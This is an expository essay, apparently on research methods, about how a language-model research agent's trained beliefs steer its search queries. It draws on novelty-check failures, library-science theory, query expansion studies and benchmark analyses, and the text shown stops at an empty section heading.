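# How trained beliefs steer what automated research agents search for

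## What it means for a research agent to search from what it already believes

A research agent is a language model that plans and carries out a research task, including the searches, with little human direction. Researchers use such agents to survey a literature, propose experiments and check whether an idea is new. The agent writes its own search queries, and at least part of their content comes from its trained prior, meaning whatever the model believes or finds likely because of its training, before it has retrieved anything. "Belief" here includes both claims the model would assert if asked and tendencies, such as favouring one name for a method over another. These tendencies matter because a search returns only what matches its query, so the agent may never find a record that is public and indexed. A record is any stored account of research, such as a paper, a proof, a forum post, a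 negative result or a registry entry.

In 2024 Chenglei Si and colleagues built a system that generates research proposals with Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they published four of the proposals as exemplars. One of them, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", described a way to measure how uncertain a language model is about its answers. It had passed the system's novelty check, which decides whether an idea has already been published. In that check, the model wrote a query for Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and used the results to write the next query, until it had 100 papers or had done ten rounds. It then picked the ten papers most similar to the proposal and compared the proposal with each.

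Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked experts to presume that such proposals were plagiarised and to look for the source. For this one, they found a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun, "Generating with Confidence", whose method matches the proposal's part for part. The proposal's "resonance graph", for example, corresponds to the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix". The paper's authors confirmed the match. Expert reviewers in the original study had missed it too. Gupta and Pruthi think this was probably because the reviewers were asked to score novelty and feasibility, not to look for a source.

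The case alone does not show whether the search missed the 2023 paper or the model saw it and overlooked the similarity. To separate these two steps, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 published papers as disguised proposals. When given a proposal and its source side by side, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised the copy 88.8% of the time and GPT-4o 89.0%. When the models had to find the source through Semantic Scholar first, the figures fell to 51.3% and 68.5%, and Gupta and Pruthi conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck. Newer models also recognise copies well. In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the novelty check of a system named CoI-Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge. It rejected 368 of 380 disguised papers when the original was in a pool of at most 20 papers, but only 31 when the original was removed. The pools were fixed lists, so the result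 gives little evidence about whether the same check would find the original on the open web.

*The Denario project* (2025) describes a novelty agent that can answer "new", "not new" or "query". The agent concludes that an idea is new if several rounds of queries return no relevant paper. That conclusion is only as reliable as the queries. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) warns that a low similarity score does not rule out earlier work that uses different terminology, a problem called vocabulary mismatch.

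### Weights, retrieval and the search loop

Training adjusts billions of numbers, a language model's weights, until the model predicts the next piece of text well across a very large collection of documents. After training, the model runs without the collection and has only what was retained in the weights. A method that thousands of documents describe in the same words leaves a strong association between the problem and the method's name. A method that a single paper describes in unusual words may leave very little, and anything published after the end of the training data leaves nothing. Gupta and Pruthi also tested their two models on memory alone, with no search and no source paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the source in 1.3% of cases and GPT-4o in 32.7%. GPT-4o probably did better partly because it had written the disguised versions.

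Retrieval gives a model information that its weights lack. A retriever is a search system that takes a query and returns a ranked list of records. The text of those records is added to the model's input, so the model can use it without any change to its weights. In the simpler arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, the model receives whatever documents the system fetches. In *Deep Research*, a survey of autonomous research agents, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) contrast this with agentic search, where the model decides what to look for, reads the results and decides again. They divide the work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report.

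Their definition of the second stage shows where the trained prior comes in. In slightly simplified notation:

Q = M(P, s, E; θ)

Here Q is the set of queries the agent writes for s, the part of the research plan P it is working on. E is the evidence gathered from earlier queries, and θ denotes the weights of the model M. A model with its own weights generates the plan from the user's question and any background material.

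Before the first search E is empty, so the first queries depend on the question, any background the user supplied, and the weights. The results then fill E, and from the second round on the agent can use names and ideas it has just read. But E holds only what earlier queries retrieved, so the weights affect every later query both directly, when the model reads the evidence and decides what to ask next, and indirectly, through their effect on which evidence was retrieved. Errors can spread the same way, and Zhang and colleagues note that a hallucinated step in a plan can cause mistakes in all the steps that follow. A query is model-originated if its key information first appeared in the model's own reasoning and in nothing it had retrieved. The first query of a run is often model-originated, unless it repeats the user's words.

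Suppose an agent searches for "semantic resonance" and uncertainty. If an abstract in the results mentions similarity graphs over a model's answers, the agent can use that phrase in its next query and may find the 2023 paper. If no abstract does, the agent may rearrange its own terms for ten rounds and keep finding similar papers. More thinking between rounds would not necessarily help. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, compare an agent to a player who sees one face of a Rubik's Cube at a time. The player cannot work out the colours on a hidden face by reasoning about the visible one, so they have to realise that something is missing and then turn the cube.

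### Two strengths of the claim

The claim that trained priors shape what an agent finds has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, retrieval helps only if the agent's training already lets it form the right query. Search could then confirm or fill in what the model partly learned in training, but could never return a record that the agent had no query for. In the weak form, trained priors make an agent much more likely to find some records than others, even when the records are equally relevant and available.

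The strong form of the claim, that an agent can find only what it already knows, becomes a truism if any successful query counts as proof that the agent knew what to ask. The claim is testable only if "already knows" means that, before the first retrieval, the model could have named the thing or described it in terms the retriever would match to the record.

Read this way, the strong form is easy to refute in principle, because it contains the word "only". One clear run would be enough, if the agent started without a concept, met it in passing in an early result, and used it in a later query to reach the record. Showing that the agent lacked the concept at the start is harder, since a model that never mentions a method may still have it somewhere in its weights. Records that introduce a new idea after the model's training data ends give the cleanest test. An indexed record would support the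 strong form if agents failed to reach it over many runs, however many rounds they got, but reached it at once when given the right query. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan propose roughly this kind of experiment. One group of agents is told which action to take to get the missing evidence. The other can take the same action but gets no hint about when to use it. The difference between the groups measures how well an agent identifies its own need.

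The weak form can be tested by changing the prior and holding the rest fixed. One could give two differently trained models the same task, retriever and number of queries, or give one model different starting hypotheses. The results would support the weak form if the retrieved records changed with the prior, and count against it if they stayed nearly the same. Low recall, the share of all relevant records that a search finds, is not enough evidence by itself, because a search can also miss records that are absent from the index or that the retriever ranks very low. Famous papers are hard to interpret because they are common in training data and also tend to rank high in search results, so an agent that mostly returns them could be following either its prior or the search engine's ranking.

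Gupta and Pruthi's figures count against the crudest version of the strong form, in which an agent can find only records it already knows about. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 1.3% on memory alone to 51.3% with search. The figures do not rule out the more careful version, because the disguised proposal gave the model plenty of material for a good query. When the model was given the source, it reached 88.8%, which is 37.5 percentage points higher than with search. Its choice of queries could explain that gap, but so could the wording of the disguise or the ranking of the results, and the experiment does not separate them.

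### Librarians, anomalies and fish oil

In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), Robert Taylor drew on interviews with special librarians and information specialists to analyse what happens when someone brings a question to a library reference desk. He thought this was difficult because the inquirer has to describe something he does not know. Taylor distinguished four levels of need. The visceral need may be only a vague dissatisfaction, which the inquirer probably cannot put into words. The conscious need is a rambling mental description of it, and the formalized need is a rational statement of the question. The compromised need is the question recast to suit what the inquirer expects the files to contain.

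A good librarian works backwards from the compromised question to the need behind it. One of Taylor's interviewees recalled a client who asked about "contact terminals". It took several exchanges to rule out spring terminals in jacks and soldered terminals before the librarian understood that the man meant the wrapped type. A research agent also presents a compromised question when it types into a search engine, but it normally has nobody to help it work back to the need. However, Taylor treated an inquiry as open-ended and expected it to change as the search went on, which is some reason to doubt the strong form of the claim.

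Around 1980 the information scientist Nicholas Belkin developed a similar idea, which he called "anomalous states of knowledge". In *ASK for Information Retrieval*, Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) present it as a restatement and perhaps an extension of Taylor's ideas. They hypothesise that a need for information arises when a person recognises an anomaly in what they know about a topic, and that the person generally cannot specify what would resolve it. The usual search system is built on the assumption that they can. It returns the text that most resembles the request, which the paper calls the best-match principle, so documents about a relevant concept the user leaves out rank very low or do not appear.

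They also argued that requests and documents are different kinds of text, because the author of a document writes down what they know, while a person making a request is trying to describe something they don't know. In their design study of 35 people, they judged best-match retrieval intuitively suitable for only two. That judgement covers a small group of users in 1982, and many retrievers now match meaning as well as words. The argument about what the user leaves out still applies, since a retriever works only from the query.

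Belkin's user recognises that something is missing, but Don Swanson, of the University of Chicago, worked on cases where apparently nobody had. In 1986 he introduced the idea of undiscovered public knowledge, useful information that is implicit in published work but that no one has put together. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, describe its basic structure. One literature establishes that A influences B, another that B influences C, and anyone who read both could suspect that A influences C. If the two literatures never cite each other, and no third article cites them together, quite possibly nobody has read them side by side.

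Swanson's first example connected dietary fish oil to Raynaud's disease, in which blood vessels, typically in the fingers, go into spasm in the cold. One link was blood viscosity, which a fatty acid in fish oil reduces and which doctors had reported to be abnormally high in Raynaud's patients. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on what fish oil does to the blood with 34 on how similar changes might help in Raynaud's, and found no citations or other bibliographic clues that marked the connection. *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989) later reported that researchers at Albany Medical College had given fish oil to Raynaud's patients in a controlled trial of 32 people and concluded that it may improve their tolerance of cold. The trial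 was small but independent of Swanson. By 1996, he and Smalheiser had described six more such connections in medicine.

A Raynaud's specialist could have found the fish oil articles in minutes by searching for "fish oil", but had no reason to. The resonance proposal failed differently, because the system did look for earlier work. A known unknown is a gap the agent is aware of and can turn into a question, as in that novelty check. An unknown unknown is something the agent has no concept of and so cannot ask about. An unsought record is one the agent could ask for, but nothing in its task prompts it to look.

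The fish oil articles were unsought records for the Raynaud's specialist. They would have been good news, but an unsought record can also contain the reason an idea will not work. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) lists a hidden refutation of a hypothesis as one form of undiscovered public knowledge.

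## How a belief becomes a query and a query reaches a record

An agent can miss a record even after it writes a good query. *Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma et al., 2026) describes a search loop in which the retriever's passages go straight into the model's input. Web agents normally also have to choose which results to open, because a search engine returns only titles and short extracts.

The chance that a particular record affects the agent's work is then a product of four terms:

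P(use) = P(Q) × P(R | Q) × P(O | Q, R) × P(U | Q, R, O)

Q means that the agent issues a query describing the record or something close to it. R means that the retriever ranks the record high enough for the agent to see it, O that the agent opens it, and U that the agent uses it. Each term is the probability of one step given that the earlier steps succeeded. If every term is 90%, the product is only about 66%, and if P(Q) is zero, the product is zero whatever the other terms are. The formula leaves out records that the agent finds by luck through a query about something else.

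The trained prior most strongly affects P(Q), the probability that the agent issues the query. It also affects whether the agent opens a result, since a title can look irrelevant if the prior favors looking elsewhere for the answer. After opening the record, the agent may still misjudge or disbelieve it. The agent's weights do not affect P(R | Q), the probability that the query returns the record, because the same query gets the same ranking whichever model submits it. However, some retrievers also have trained priors.

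Gupta and Pruthi's plagiarism figures allow a rough estimate of these terms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate when given the source approximates the last term. Dividing its success rate with search by that figure gives about 58% for the product of the other three terms, and the same calculation for GPT-4o gives 77%. Both estimates assume that a model recognises a source as well among a batch of search results as when given it directly, which may be too generous.

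### Why more searching does not cure a shared blind spot

Agents usually send many queries, so they may find a record even if each query has a low chance of hitting it. In a hypothetical case where an agent sends 40 independent queries, each with a 5% chance of hitting the record, the probability that all of them miss is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the agent finds the record about 87% of the time.

Now suppose the agent forms a belief at the start of each run and bases every query on it. In 80% of runs, the belief leads to queries that cannot find the record. For example, the agent might think the problem belongs to statistics when the record is in a control theory journal and uses that field's terms. In the other 20% of runs, each query has a 25% chance of finding the record. The average chance per query is still 5%, but a run of 40 queries finds the record only 20% of the time.

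| Queries in the run | Independent queries | Queries that share one belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 40 | 87% | 20% |
| 400 | almost 100% | 20% |

In general, if the agent holds belief b with probability P(b), and a query under that belief hits with probability p_b, the chance of success after n queries is

Σ P(b) × [1 − (1 − p_b)ⁿ]

As n grows, the bracket approaches 1 for any belief that gives the record some chance of being found and stays at 0 for a belief that gives it none. More queries can therefore raise success only up to the share of runs in which the belief gives the record some chance. Forty queries may look varied and still all be about the wrong field. An experimenter who measured only the average hit rate per query could not tell the two agents apart.

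The example gives queries under the wrong belief exactly zero chance of success, which may be too pessimistic for a real case. If each such query instead has one chance in a thousand, the overall chance of success is 23% with 40 queries and 46% after a tenfold increase to 400. Restarting may be more efficient. If each run draws its belief independently, ten runs find the record with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the belief is fixed in the weights and returns in every run, restarting the same model doesn't help. The example also assumes that nothing the agent reads changes its belief. How much retrieved evidence redirects agents' queries has to be measured.

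A shared blind spot also makes an empty search much weaker evidence that no record exists. Suppose a novelty check starts with a 50% chance that somebody has already published an idea, and 40 queries find nothing. With independent queries, the chance that an earlier paper exists falls to about 11%. With the shared belief it falls only to 44%, because the search would probably have found nothing even if an earlier paper existed.

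### A formal treatment of where an agent can search

Song (2025), in *Where to Search*, gives a mathematical account of agents whose prior limits where they can go. The agent moves between states, and a number from 0 to 1 gives the strength of each possible move. An outer boundary, which Song calls the safety envelope, marks every move as allowed (1) or not allowed (0). This turns the search into a map of one-way links. For a starting state f and a target g, Song counts the routes of each length and adds them up:

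P(p) = N₀ + N₁p + N₂p² + N₃p³ + …

Song's coverage index is based on the sum of Nₙpⁿ over all n, where Nₙ is the number of allowed routes with n steps. The parameter p, between 0 and 1, gives long routes less weight than short ones and is not a probability. The index is 1 − p_c, where p_c is the smallest p at which the sum reaches 1. With two routes of two steps each, the sum is 2p², which reaches 1 at p ≈ 0.71, so the index is about 0.29. Longer or fewer routes lower the index. If there is no allowed route, the sum is zero for every p and the index is 0, however long the agent continues.

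Song does not apply this to literature search, but one could. A state would be the current query together with everything the agent has read, and the target would be a state in which the record has come up. A shared blind spot would be a missing link, and a hint from a user or a lucky phrase in an abstract would be a waypoint that joins two parts of the map. For this case, Song derives a lower bound. The index for the whole journey is at least as high as the lower of the two indices for its halves, provided the routes do not loop back through the waypoint.

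The definitions make the idea of an unreachable record precise, but they do not show that any real record is unreachable for a real agent. Song tested the theory on language models choosing steps on a small grid and on symbolic regression, where a system looks for a formula that fits data. Ten runs of the regression system gave 34,651 observed moves. After Song dropped moves that made up 10% or less of those from a given formula, only about 2% of the formulas lay on loops, so the search rarely returned to where it had been. Because of that filter, a link missing from the map may be a rare move rather than an impossible one. Another weakness is that the index gives a target with exactly one route a score of 0, the same as a target with none, because pⁿ reaches 1 only at p = 1. Song also defines the length of the shortest route, which does distinguish the two cases. Song leaves fuller experimental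 validation to future work.

### Different words for the same thing

An agent can have the right idea and still miss a record because its query uses different words from the record. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, studied the words people spontaneously choose for things in five domains, including text-editing commands and recipes. In every domain, the chance that two people favoured the same term was below 20%. Brennan (1996), in *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, gives their range as 7% to 18%.

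Furnas and colleagues write, in a passage that the blogger Patrick Durusau reproduces, that no single access word, however well chosen, covers more than a small proportion of attempts. Expert cooks in the recipe data were no better than novices at picking keywords that other people would use. The group favoured storing many alternative names for each item, which improved success three- to fivefold. The drawback of adding names is that people may use the same one for different things. According to Brennan, when two people used the same term in an application with only 25 commands, the chance that they meant the same command was 15%.

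The group also estimated that letting a user try three words would raise the chance of a match to between 21% and 45%. This estimate treats a person's second and third words as if they were other people's first words, which is probably optimistic. In the text-editing data, two people chose the same verb for a correction 8% of the time, but one person who met the same kind of correction twice repeated the verb 34% of the time. One person's attempts resemble each other, and one model's queries probably do too.

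These figures come from single words that people chose in the 1980s. A modern query contains several words and a paper's abstract contains a couple of hundred, so there are many more chances for a word to match. People also adjust their wording to the system. In Brennan's experiments, even when a simulated database had interpreted users' own term correctly, they switched to the database's term 37% of the time in text and 58% in speech. An agent can likewise adopt terms from the abstracts it retrieves.

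### Keyword search and embedding search

Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the query. BM25, the standard method, adds up a score for each query word that a document contains and gives rare words more weight. A document with none of the words scores zero, whatever its topic. A search for "resonance graph" gives a paper no credit for containing the phrase "weighted adjacency matrix".

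Embedding search uses a neural network to turn the query and each document into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. Texts with similar meanings tend to get nearby vectors, so a query about heart attacks can retrieve a paper that says only "myocardial infarction". But the network learned this from text, so it may place a new or very specialised term badly. The results therefore depend less on the agent's wording, but they also depend on what the network learned.

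Neither keyword search nor embedding search does better on every kind of question. In *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025) ran BM25, a keyword method, and Contriever, an embedding retriever, on the same questions. They split each set of questions by whether a language model could answer them, so each method has two recall figures per set. On general-knowledge questions, Contriever had 42% and 48% of the relevant passages in its top 100 results, against 24% and 30% for BM25. On biomedical questions, BM25 did better, with 65% and 83% against 56% and 70%, probably because these questions often contain exact names of genes, drugs and diseases, which keyword search handles well.

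### Searching with a guessed answer

Query expansion adds text to a query to bring its wording closer to that of a record. Two methods from 2023 have a language model write that text. HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings) asks the model for a passage that would answer the question and uses the passage for embedding search. Query2doc adds the passage to the original query. *Generative Query Expansion with Multilingual LLMs for Cross-Lingual Information Retrieval* (2025) explains why this suits embedding search, which can do badly when it compares a short query with long documents. In 1982, Belkin and colleagues had pointed to much the same mismatch between requests and documents.

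The generated passage may contain errors. The hope is that it will still resemble a real document closely enough to retrieve one. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, asked whether the passages are really hypothetical, or whether the model is repeating what it read in training. In their version of HyDE the search vector is the average of two others:

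v = ½ [g(q) + g(d)]

Here q is the query, d is the generated passage, and g is the network that produces the vectors, so half of the search vector comes from text the model wrote before it retrieved anything. Query2doc repeats the query five times, adds the passage and searches with BM25.

Yoon and colleagues tested seven models on three fact-checking benchmarks, which involve finding evidence for or against a claim. They split each generated passage into sentences, removed near-copies of the claim, and counted the claim as matched if GPT-4o-mini judged that the known correct evidence entailed any remaining sentence. The share of matched claims ranged from 27.6% to 83.5%, depending on the model, method and benchmark. On SciFact, which has 693 scientific claims and 5,183 abstracts to search, Contriever alone retrieved 55.1% of the relevant evidence in its top five results. HyDE with GPT-4o-mini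 raised this to 61.2%. Its recall was 68.4% for matched claims but 50.8% for unmatched ones, which was lower than Contriever's recall across all claims. The pattern was similar across the benchmarks and models, and they conclude that the gains were consistent only where the passage contained a sentence entailed by the correct evidence.

That conclusion calls for caution. The 55.1% covers all the claims, and the unmatched ones may be harder for any retriever. A match also doesn't prove memory, since a model can reword a true claim into a sentence that the evidence entails without having seen the evidence. Yoon and colleagues studied only fact-checking and do not claim to have shown a causal link.

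Abe and colleagues avoid the problem of harder claims by comparing each group of queries with its own results before expansion. On web search questions with BM25, a Query2doc passage from GPT-3.5 raised recall in the top 100 by 9.7 percentage points when the model could answer the question, but by only 1.9 when it could not. With Contriever on biomedical questions, passages from a small Llama model made almost no difference when the model knew the answer and lowered recall by 9.5 points when it did not. With BM25 on the same biomedical questions, however, both groups gained between two and three points. Results depended less on what the model knew when it reworded the question instead of guessing the answer.

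Their results for ambiguous queries are even closer to the problem of a shared belief. When the Llama model added keywords to web topics with four or more possible subtopics, the ranking of the top ten results improved, but recall in the top 100 fell from 58.8% to 41.4%. The model had expanded the query towards a popular reading and pushed out documents about the others. An agent that looked only at the first ten results would have seen only the improvement. Both models are old by the standards of 2026, and newer ones can answer more of these questions, but a new result is still unfamiliar to any model trained before it appeared.

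Expansion remains in use. *RAG without Forgetting* (2026) compares nine expansion methods, including HyDE, and *Query Expansion Should Be Coordinated* (2026) notes that the effect of generated text varies with the query, the dataset and the retriever. *Generated Query Expansion Still Helps Strong Sparse Retrieval* (2026), which cites Yoon and colleagues, reaches the conclusion stated in its title. This benefit is compatible with leakage, because a generated passage can improve a search whether the model recalled it from memory or guessed well.

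Filtering the test questions would help to separate the two. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026) describes such a filter, built for a different purpose. The organisers wanted simulated expert models to answer from retrieved documents alone, so they removed every query the underlying model could already answer. They consider it impossible to completely separate a model's trained knowledge from its ability to write. If expansion still helped on questions that passed such a filter, that would be better evidence that a guess can help retrieve information the model lacks.

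### When a rough description is enough

Similarity search can find a record without its exact name, which is a serious objection to the strong form of the claim, that an agent can find only what it already knows how to ask for. An agent that has never heard of the 2023 paper behind the "semantic resonance" proposal could search for ways to measure a model's uncertainty by sampling several answers and comparing them. A good embedding retriever would have a fair chance of returning the paper, even though nothing in the query comes from it. The SciFact results also give this objection some support. Even for the unmatched claims, about half of the relevant evidence was in the top five results, because the claim described what to look for well enough that the model did not need to state the evidence in advance.

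A rough description can still find a record if it fits few others. The agent that Liu and colleagues trained retrieves three passages per turn for at most five turns, or at most 15 passages per question. If a description fits 200 papers about equally well, the one the agent needs may rank 60th, and the agent will probably never retrieve it. A more exact term would raise the paper's rank, but the agent may not be able to produce one.

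A description can also be accurate but describe the wrong thing. An agent may be convinced that a model's uncertainty has to come from its internal probabilities, and it can describe that approach well enough that the retriever returns papers about it. A better embedding model would not correct the mistake, and might return the wrong papers more reliably.

The fish oil case is harder still, because the useful record did not resemble the problem. A full description of Raynaud's disease resembles other papers on Raynaud's disease. To write a query similar to the fish oil articles, a searcher would have needed to mention blood viscosity or something like it, and so to know part of the connection already. Most search agents use retrievers that rank passages by similarity, but Liu and colleagues point out that a similar passage is not always useful. They trained a retriever to prefer passages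 that led the agent to a correct final answer, and it did better than the alternatives on seven question-answering benchmarks. It also receives the user's original question along with the agent's query, so the user's words stay in the search even if the agent drops them. But its training examples of useful passages all came from the top 20 that an existing retriever had returned for the agent's own queries, so it could not learn from useful passages that were too different from those queries.

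## Whether agents' queries follow their own hypotheses or the evidence they find

An agent that starts with a wrong belief can still find the right record if something it reads changes its next query. Two studies offer evidence on how often this happens. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that more than half of agents' queries start from the model's own reasoning. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of the new words in agents' queries had already appeared in their search results. These findings can both be true because the first counts queries and the second counts new words, but neither shows what caused a query. An experiment that planted hypotheses in agents and recorded their searches comes closer to showing the cause.

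### Three tests on BrowseComp

*LiveBrowseComp*, a paper from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, examines whether agents find answers by searching or already suspect them and search for confirmation. It mainly uses BrowseComp, OpenAI's benchmark of 1,266 questions for agents that browse the web. A typical question gives several obscure clues about a person or an institution and asks for the name.

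The researchers first took away all tools and had six models answer from memory. They counted a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. MiniMax M2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, solved 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions this way, and the average over six models and four benchmarks was 38.9%. One of the benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam, consists of expert academic questions, so a fair score without search is to be expected. The BrowseComp result is more surprising, because OpenAI designed those questions to require browsing. The researchers do not claim that the models had memorised the questions. A model with broad knowledge can sometimes work out the answer from the clues.

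An agent often has a good candidate answer before its first query, but it may still gain a lot from searching. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% of BrowseComp from memory and gained 49.4 points with tools, while MiniMax M2.5 gained 28.5.

For the second test, the team controlled what a search could return by using BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of the questions that comes with a fixed library of documents and labels for the ones that support each answer. They removed the supporting documents and left the irrelevant ones and the "hard negatives", which look relevant but do not help. With search access to the remaining documents, the agents scored 6.2% on average, compared with 26.1% when the same models answered without tools. Kimi-K2.6 scored 25.5% without tools and 2.3% with search.

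The team takes this as a sign that agents search to confirm what they already think, and go wrong when they find no confirmation. But an agent that trusted its own hypothesis and ignored its search results would have kept the right answer. The score fell by about three quarters, so the search results, or the lack of useful ones, must have changed many answers.

The prompts may explain part of the drop. In the memory test, models were told to make their best guess when uncertain, whereas search agents were told by default to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that remembered the right name but found nothing to support it therefore had some reason to leave it out of its answer. Running the blocked search with the same instruction to guess would show how much of the drop comes from searching itself.

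The third test separated model-originated queries from retrieval-originated ones, whose key information first appeared in a retrieved document. For all four open-weight models tested, more than half of the queries were model-originated. That share rose above 60% in later rounds, even though the agents had by then collected names and ideas from their reading. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes the chart as reaching 70–80%. After a search returned a supporting document, its evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time, depending on the model.

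The team calls the whole pattern intrinsic knowledge dependence. Agents form hypotheses from what their weights contain and use retrieval mainly to check them.

However, a model-originated query can be a good one. One of the team's own questions mentions an agency whose acronym is also an English question word. A model can work out without searching that this is the World Health Organization, and a query containing that name would count as model-originated. Evidence can also shape a query without supplying its key words, for example when a page rules out one candidate and the agent moves on to another it thought of itself. The low use of supporting documents is harder to excuse, although some of those documents may have confirmed a clue the agent had already resolved.

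### Facts newer than the training data

If agents depend on what they already know, they should do worse on facts they cannot know. *LiveBrowseComp* tests this with a benchmark of the same name. Each of its 335 questions needs at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts came from six regularly updated sources, including a film database, a register of software vulnerabilities and a catalogue of earthquakes, and the team left out widely covered events. Reviewers rejected a question if older pages could replace all the recent ones, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes. Without tools, every model scored below 2%.

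With search, the eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new questions, averaged over four attempts. The same models had scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp. The team describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but subtracting their scores gives drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points. Nine of the eleven models dropped between 27 and 36 points, and the other two, both DeepSeek models, dropped less. Human searchers solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of a BrowseComp sample, and took about as long on each, so the new questions do not seem to be harder in themselves.

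The loss of remembered answers probably explains much of the drop. But MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the older questions from memory and GLM-5.1 only 23.3%, yet GLM-5.1's score fell slightly more on the new benchmark, by 34.1 points against 32.4. If memory were the whole explanation, MiniMax should have lost far more. The search service that all the agents used may also cover obscure recent pages less well than older ones. The ranking of the models changed somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and the new benchmark, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart.

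These scores also bear on the strong form of the claim, that retrieval helps only an agent that already knows what to ask. The agents answered 28% to 43% of questions that they could almost never answer from memory, so they plainly found information that was not in their weights. A defender of the strong form could reply that each question describes its target, and that an agent still needs trained knowledge to decode a clue like the one about the acronym. A model with a memory score below 2% lacked the answers but may still have had much of the knowledge needed to write a good query.

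On BrowseComp, many runs ended after very few searches, presumably because the agent had a candidate answer in mind and checked it. On the new benchmark, far fewer runs were this short, and the typical run was longer.

### Shared words in 14 million searches

Ning and colleagues studied agents in everyday use through the logs of DeepResearchGym, an open search service that gives research agents access to fixed snapshots of the web. The service logged 14.44 million search requests from outside users between June and December 2025. Ning and colleagues grouped these into 3.97 million sessions, just under half of which had only one query. They reran the queries from a sample of the longer sessions to reconstruct the results each agent had received.

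They then measured what they call the context-driven term adoption rate. Let N be the set of words in a query that were not in the query just before it, leaving out very common words such as "the". Let C be the set of words in all the results returned so far. Then

adoption rate = |N ∩ C| / |N|

which is the share of new words that the agent could have picked up from its results. In one pair of queries from the logs, "Recent climate data Durban" became "Average temperature in Durban 2025". The new words are "average", "temperature" and "2025". If the earlier results contained the first two but not the third, the rate would be two thirds.

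The rate averaged 54.35%, or 48.54% when C included only the latest results. It was 78.35% when the agent narrowed its query and 69.59% when it moved to a related aspect of the topic, but only 20.92% when it more or less repeated itself. The last figure is low partly because Ning and colleagues set the rate to zero when a query has no new words. Near-repeats made up about a third of all steps, and without them the average would be about 70%.

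Ning and colleagues caution that a shared word does not show that the evidence caused the query. Any model could produce the phrase "average temperature" without reading a page about Durban. Pages on a topic contain most of the words that someone would use to ask about it, so there would be a good deal of overlap even if the agent ignored its results. One could estimate this overlap by checking the same new words against pages on the topic that the agent never saw.

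The measure also compares each query only with the one before it. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026), another analysis of query traces, found that agents tend to alternate between substantially rewording queries and resubmitting earlier ones. When an agent returns to an old query, many of the query's words count as new again, and the results it returned earlier probably contain them, which would raise the rate. Exact matching lowers the rate because it doesn't count synonyms of words the agent has read.

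### How both figures can hold

The adoption rate and the classification of queries by origin can give very different impressions of the same run. Suppose an agent writes a query with six new words. Five are ordinary words that appeared in its results, so the adoption rate is 83%. The sixth is the name of a candidate that the model thought of itself. Because that name is the query's key information, the query counts as model-originated.

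*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent working on a BrowseComp question connected the clues to the singer Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic without any evidence. It kept collecting material about them even though some of what it retrieved contradicted the question. The first search for Bruno Mars probably returned many words about him, which later queries could borrow. The adoption rate could then be high even though the search was based on the model's own mistaken idea.

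The tasks differ as well. Ning and colleagues had a language model sort the sessions by purpose, and it classified nearly 89% as searches for simple facts, with queries such as "Who owns Handi-Snacks?". An agent needs no hypothesis to answer that, but guessing a candidate and checking it against the clues is a sensible way to solve BrowseComp questions. The logs also do not record which models sent the queries, what instructions they had, or whether they found the right answer.

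Sang and colleagues trace queries more finely. They link each part of a query to the original question, to evidence from an earlier search, or, if it came from neither, to prior knowledge. This separates out queries that only repeat the question, which the division into model-originated and retrieval-originated queries does not do. A language model does most of the tracing, and its links agreed well with those that people drew by hand for 100 runs (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement).

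Across 1,350 runs by five agents, Sang and colleagues found that wrong answers were more common when the final answer relied partly on unsupported prior knowledge. Such knowledge was a weaker sign of a wrong answer when they counted it anywhere in the run. On one benchmark, counting it this way lowered the chance that their score ranked a correct run above an incorrect one from 84.0% to 77.7%. A guess that starts a search may therefore do little harm if the agent then checks it. However, this is a correlation, and a difficult question could cause both the unsupported guess and the wrong answer.

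How much queries build on earlier results also depends on the model. Sang and colleagues ran Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent with its own model and then with GPT-5. On BrowseComp, the longest chains of linked searches typically had a length of 16 with the original model and 3 with GPT-5. Across all three benchmarks, the agent answered 57.4% of questions correctly with the original model and 58.1% with GPT-5. GPT-5 may have searched more efficiently or known enough to skip steps, but chain length alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

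To find out whether evidence causes a query, an experimenter has to change the evidence and see whether the next query changes. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this with an agent that searches Wikipedia, changing the documents the agent receives between one query and the next. The reverse experiment keeps the documents fixed and changes the agent's initial beliefs.

### Planting a wrong hypothesis

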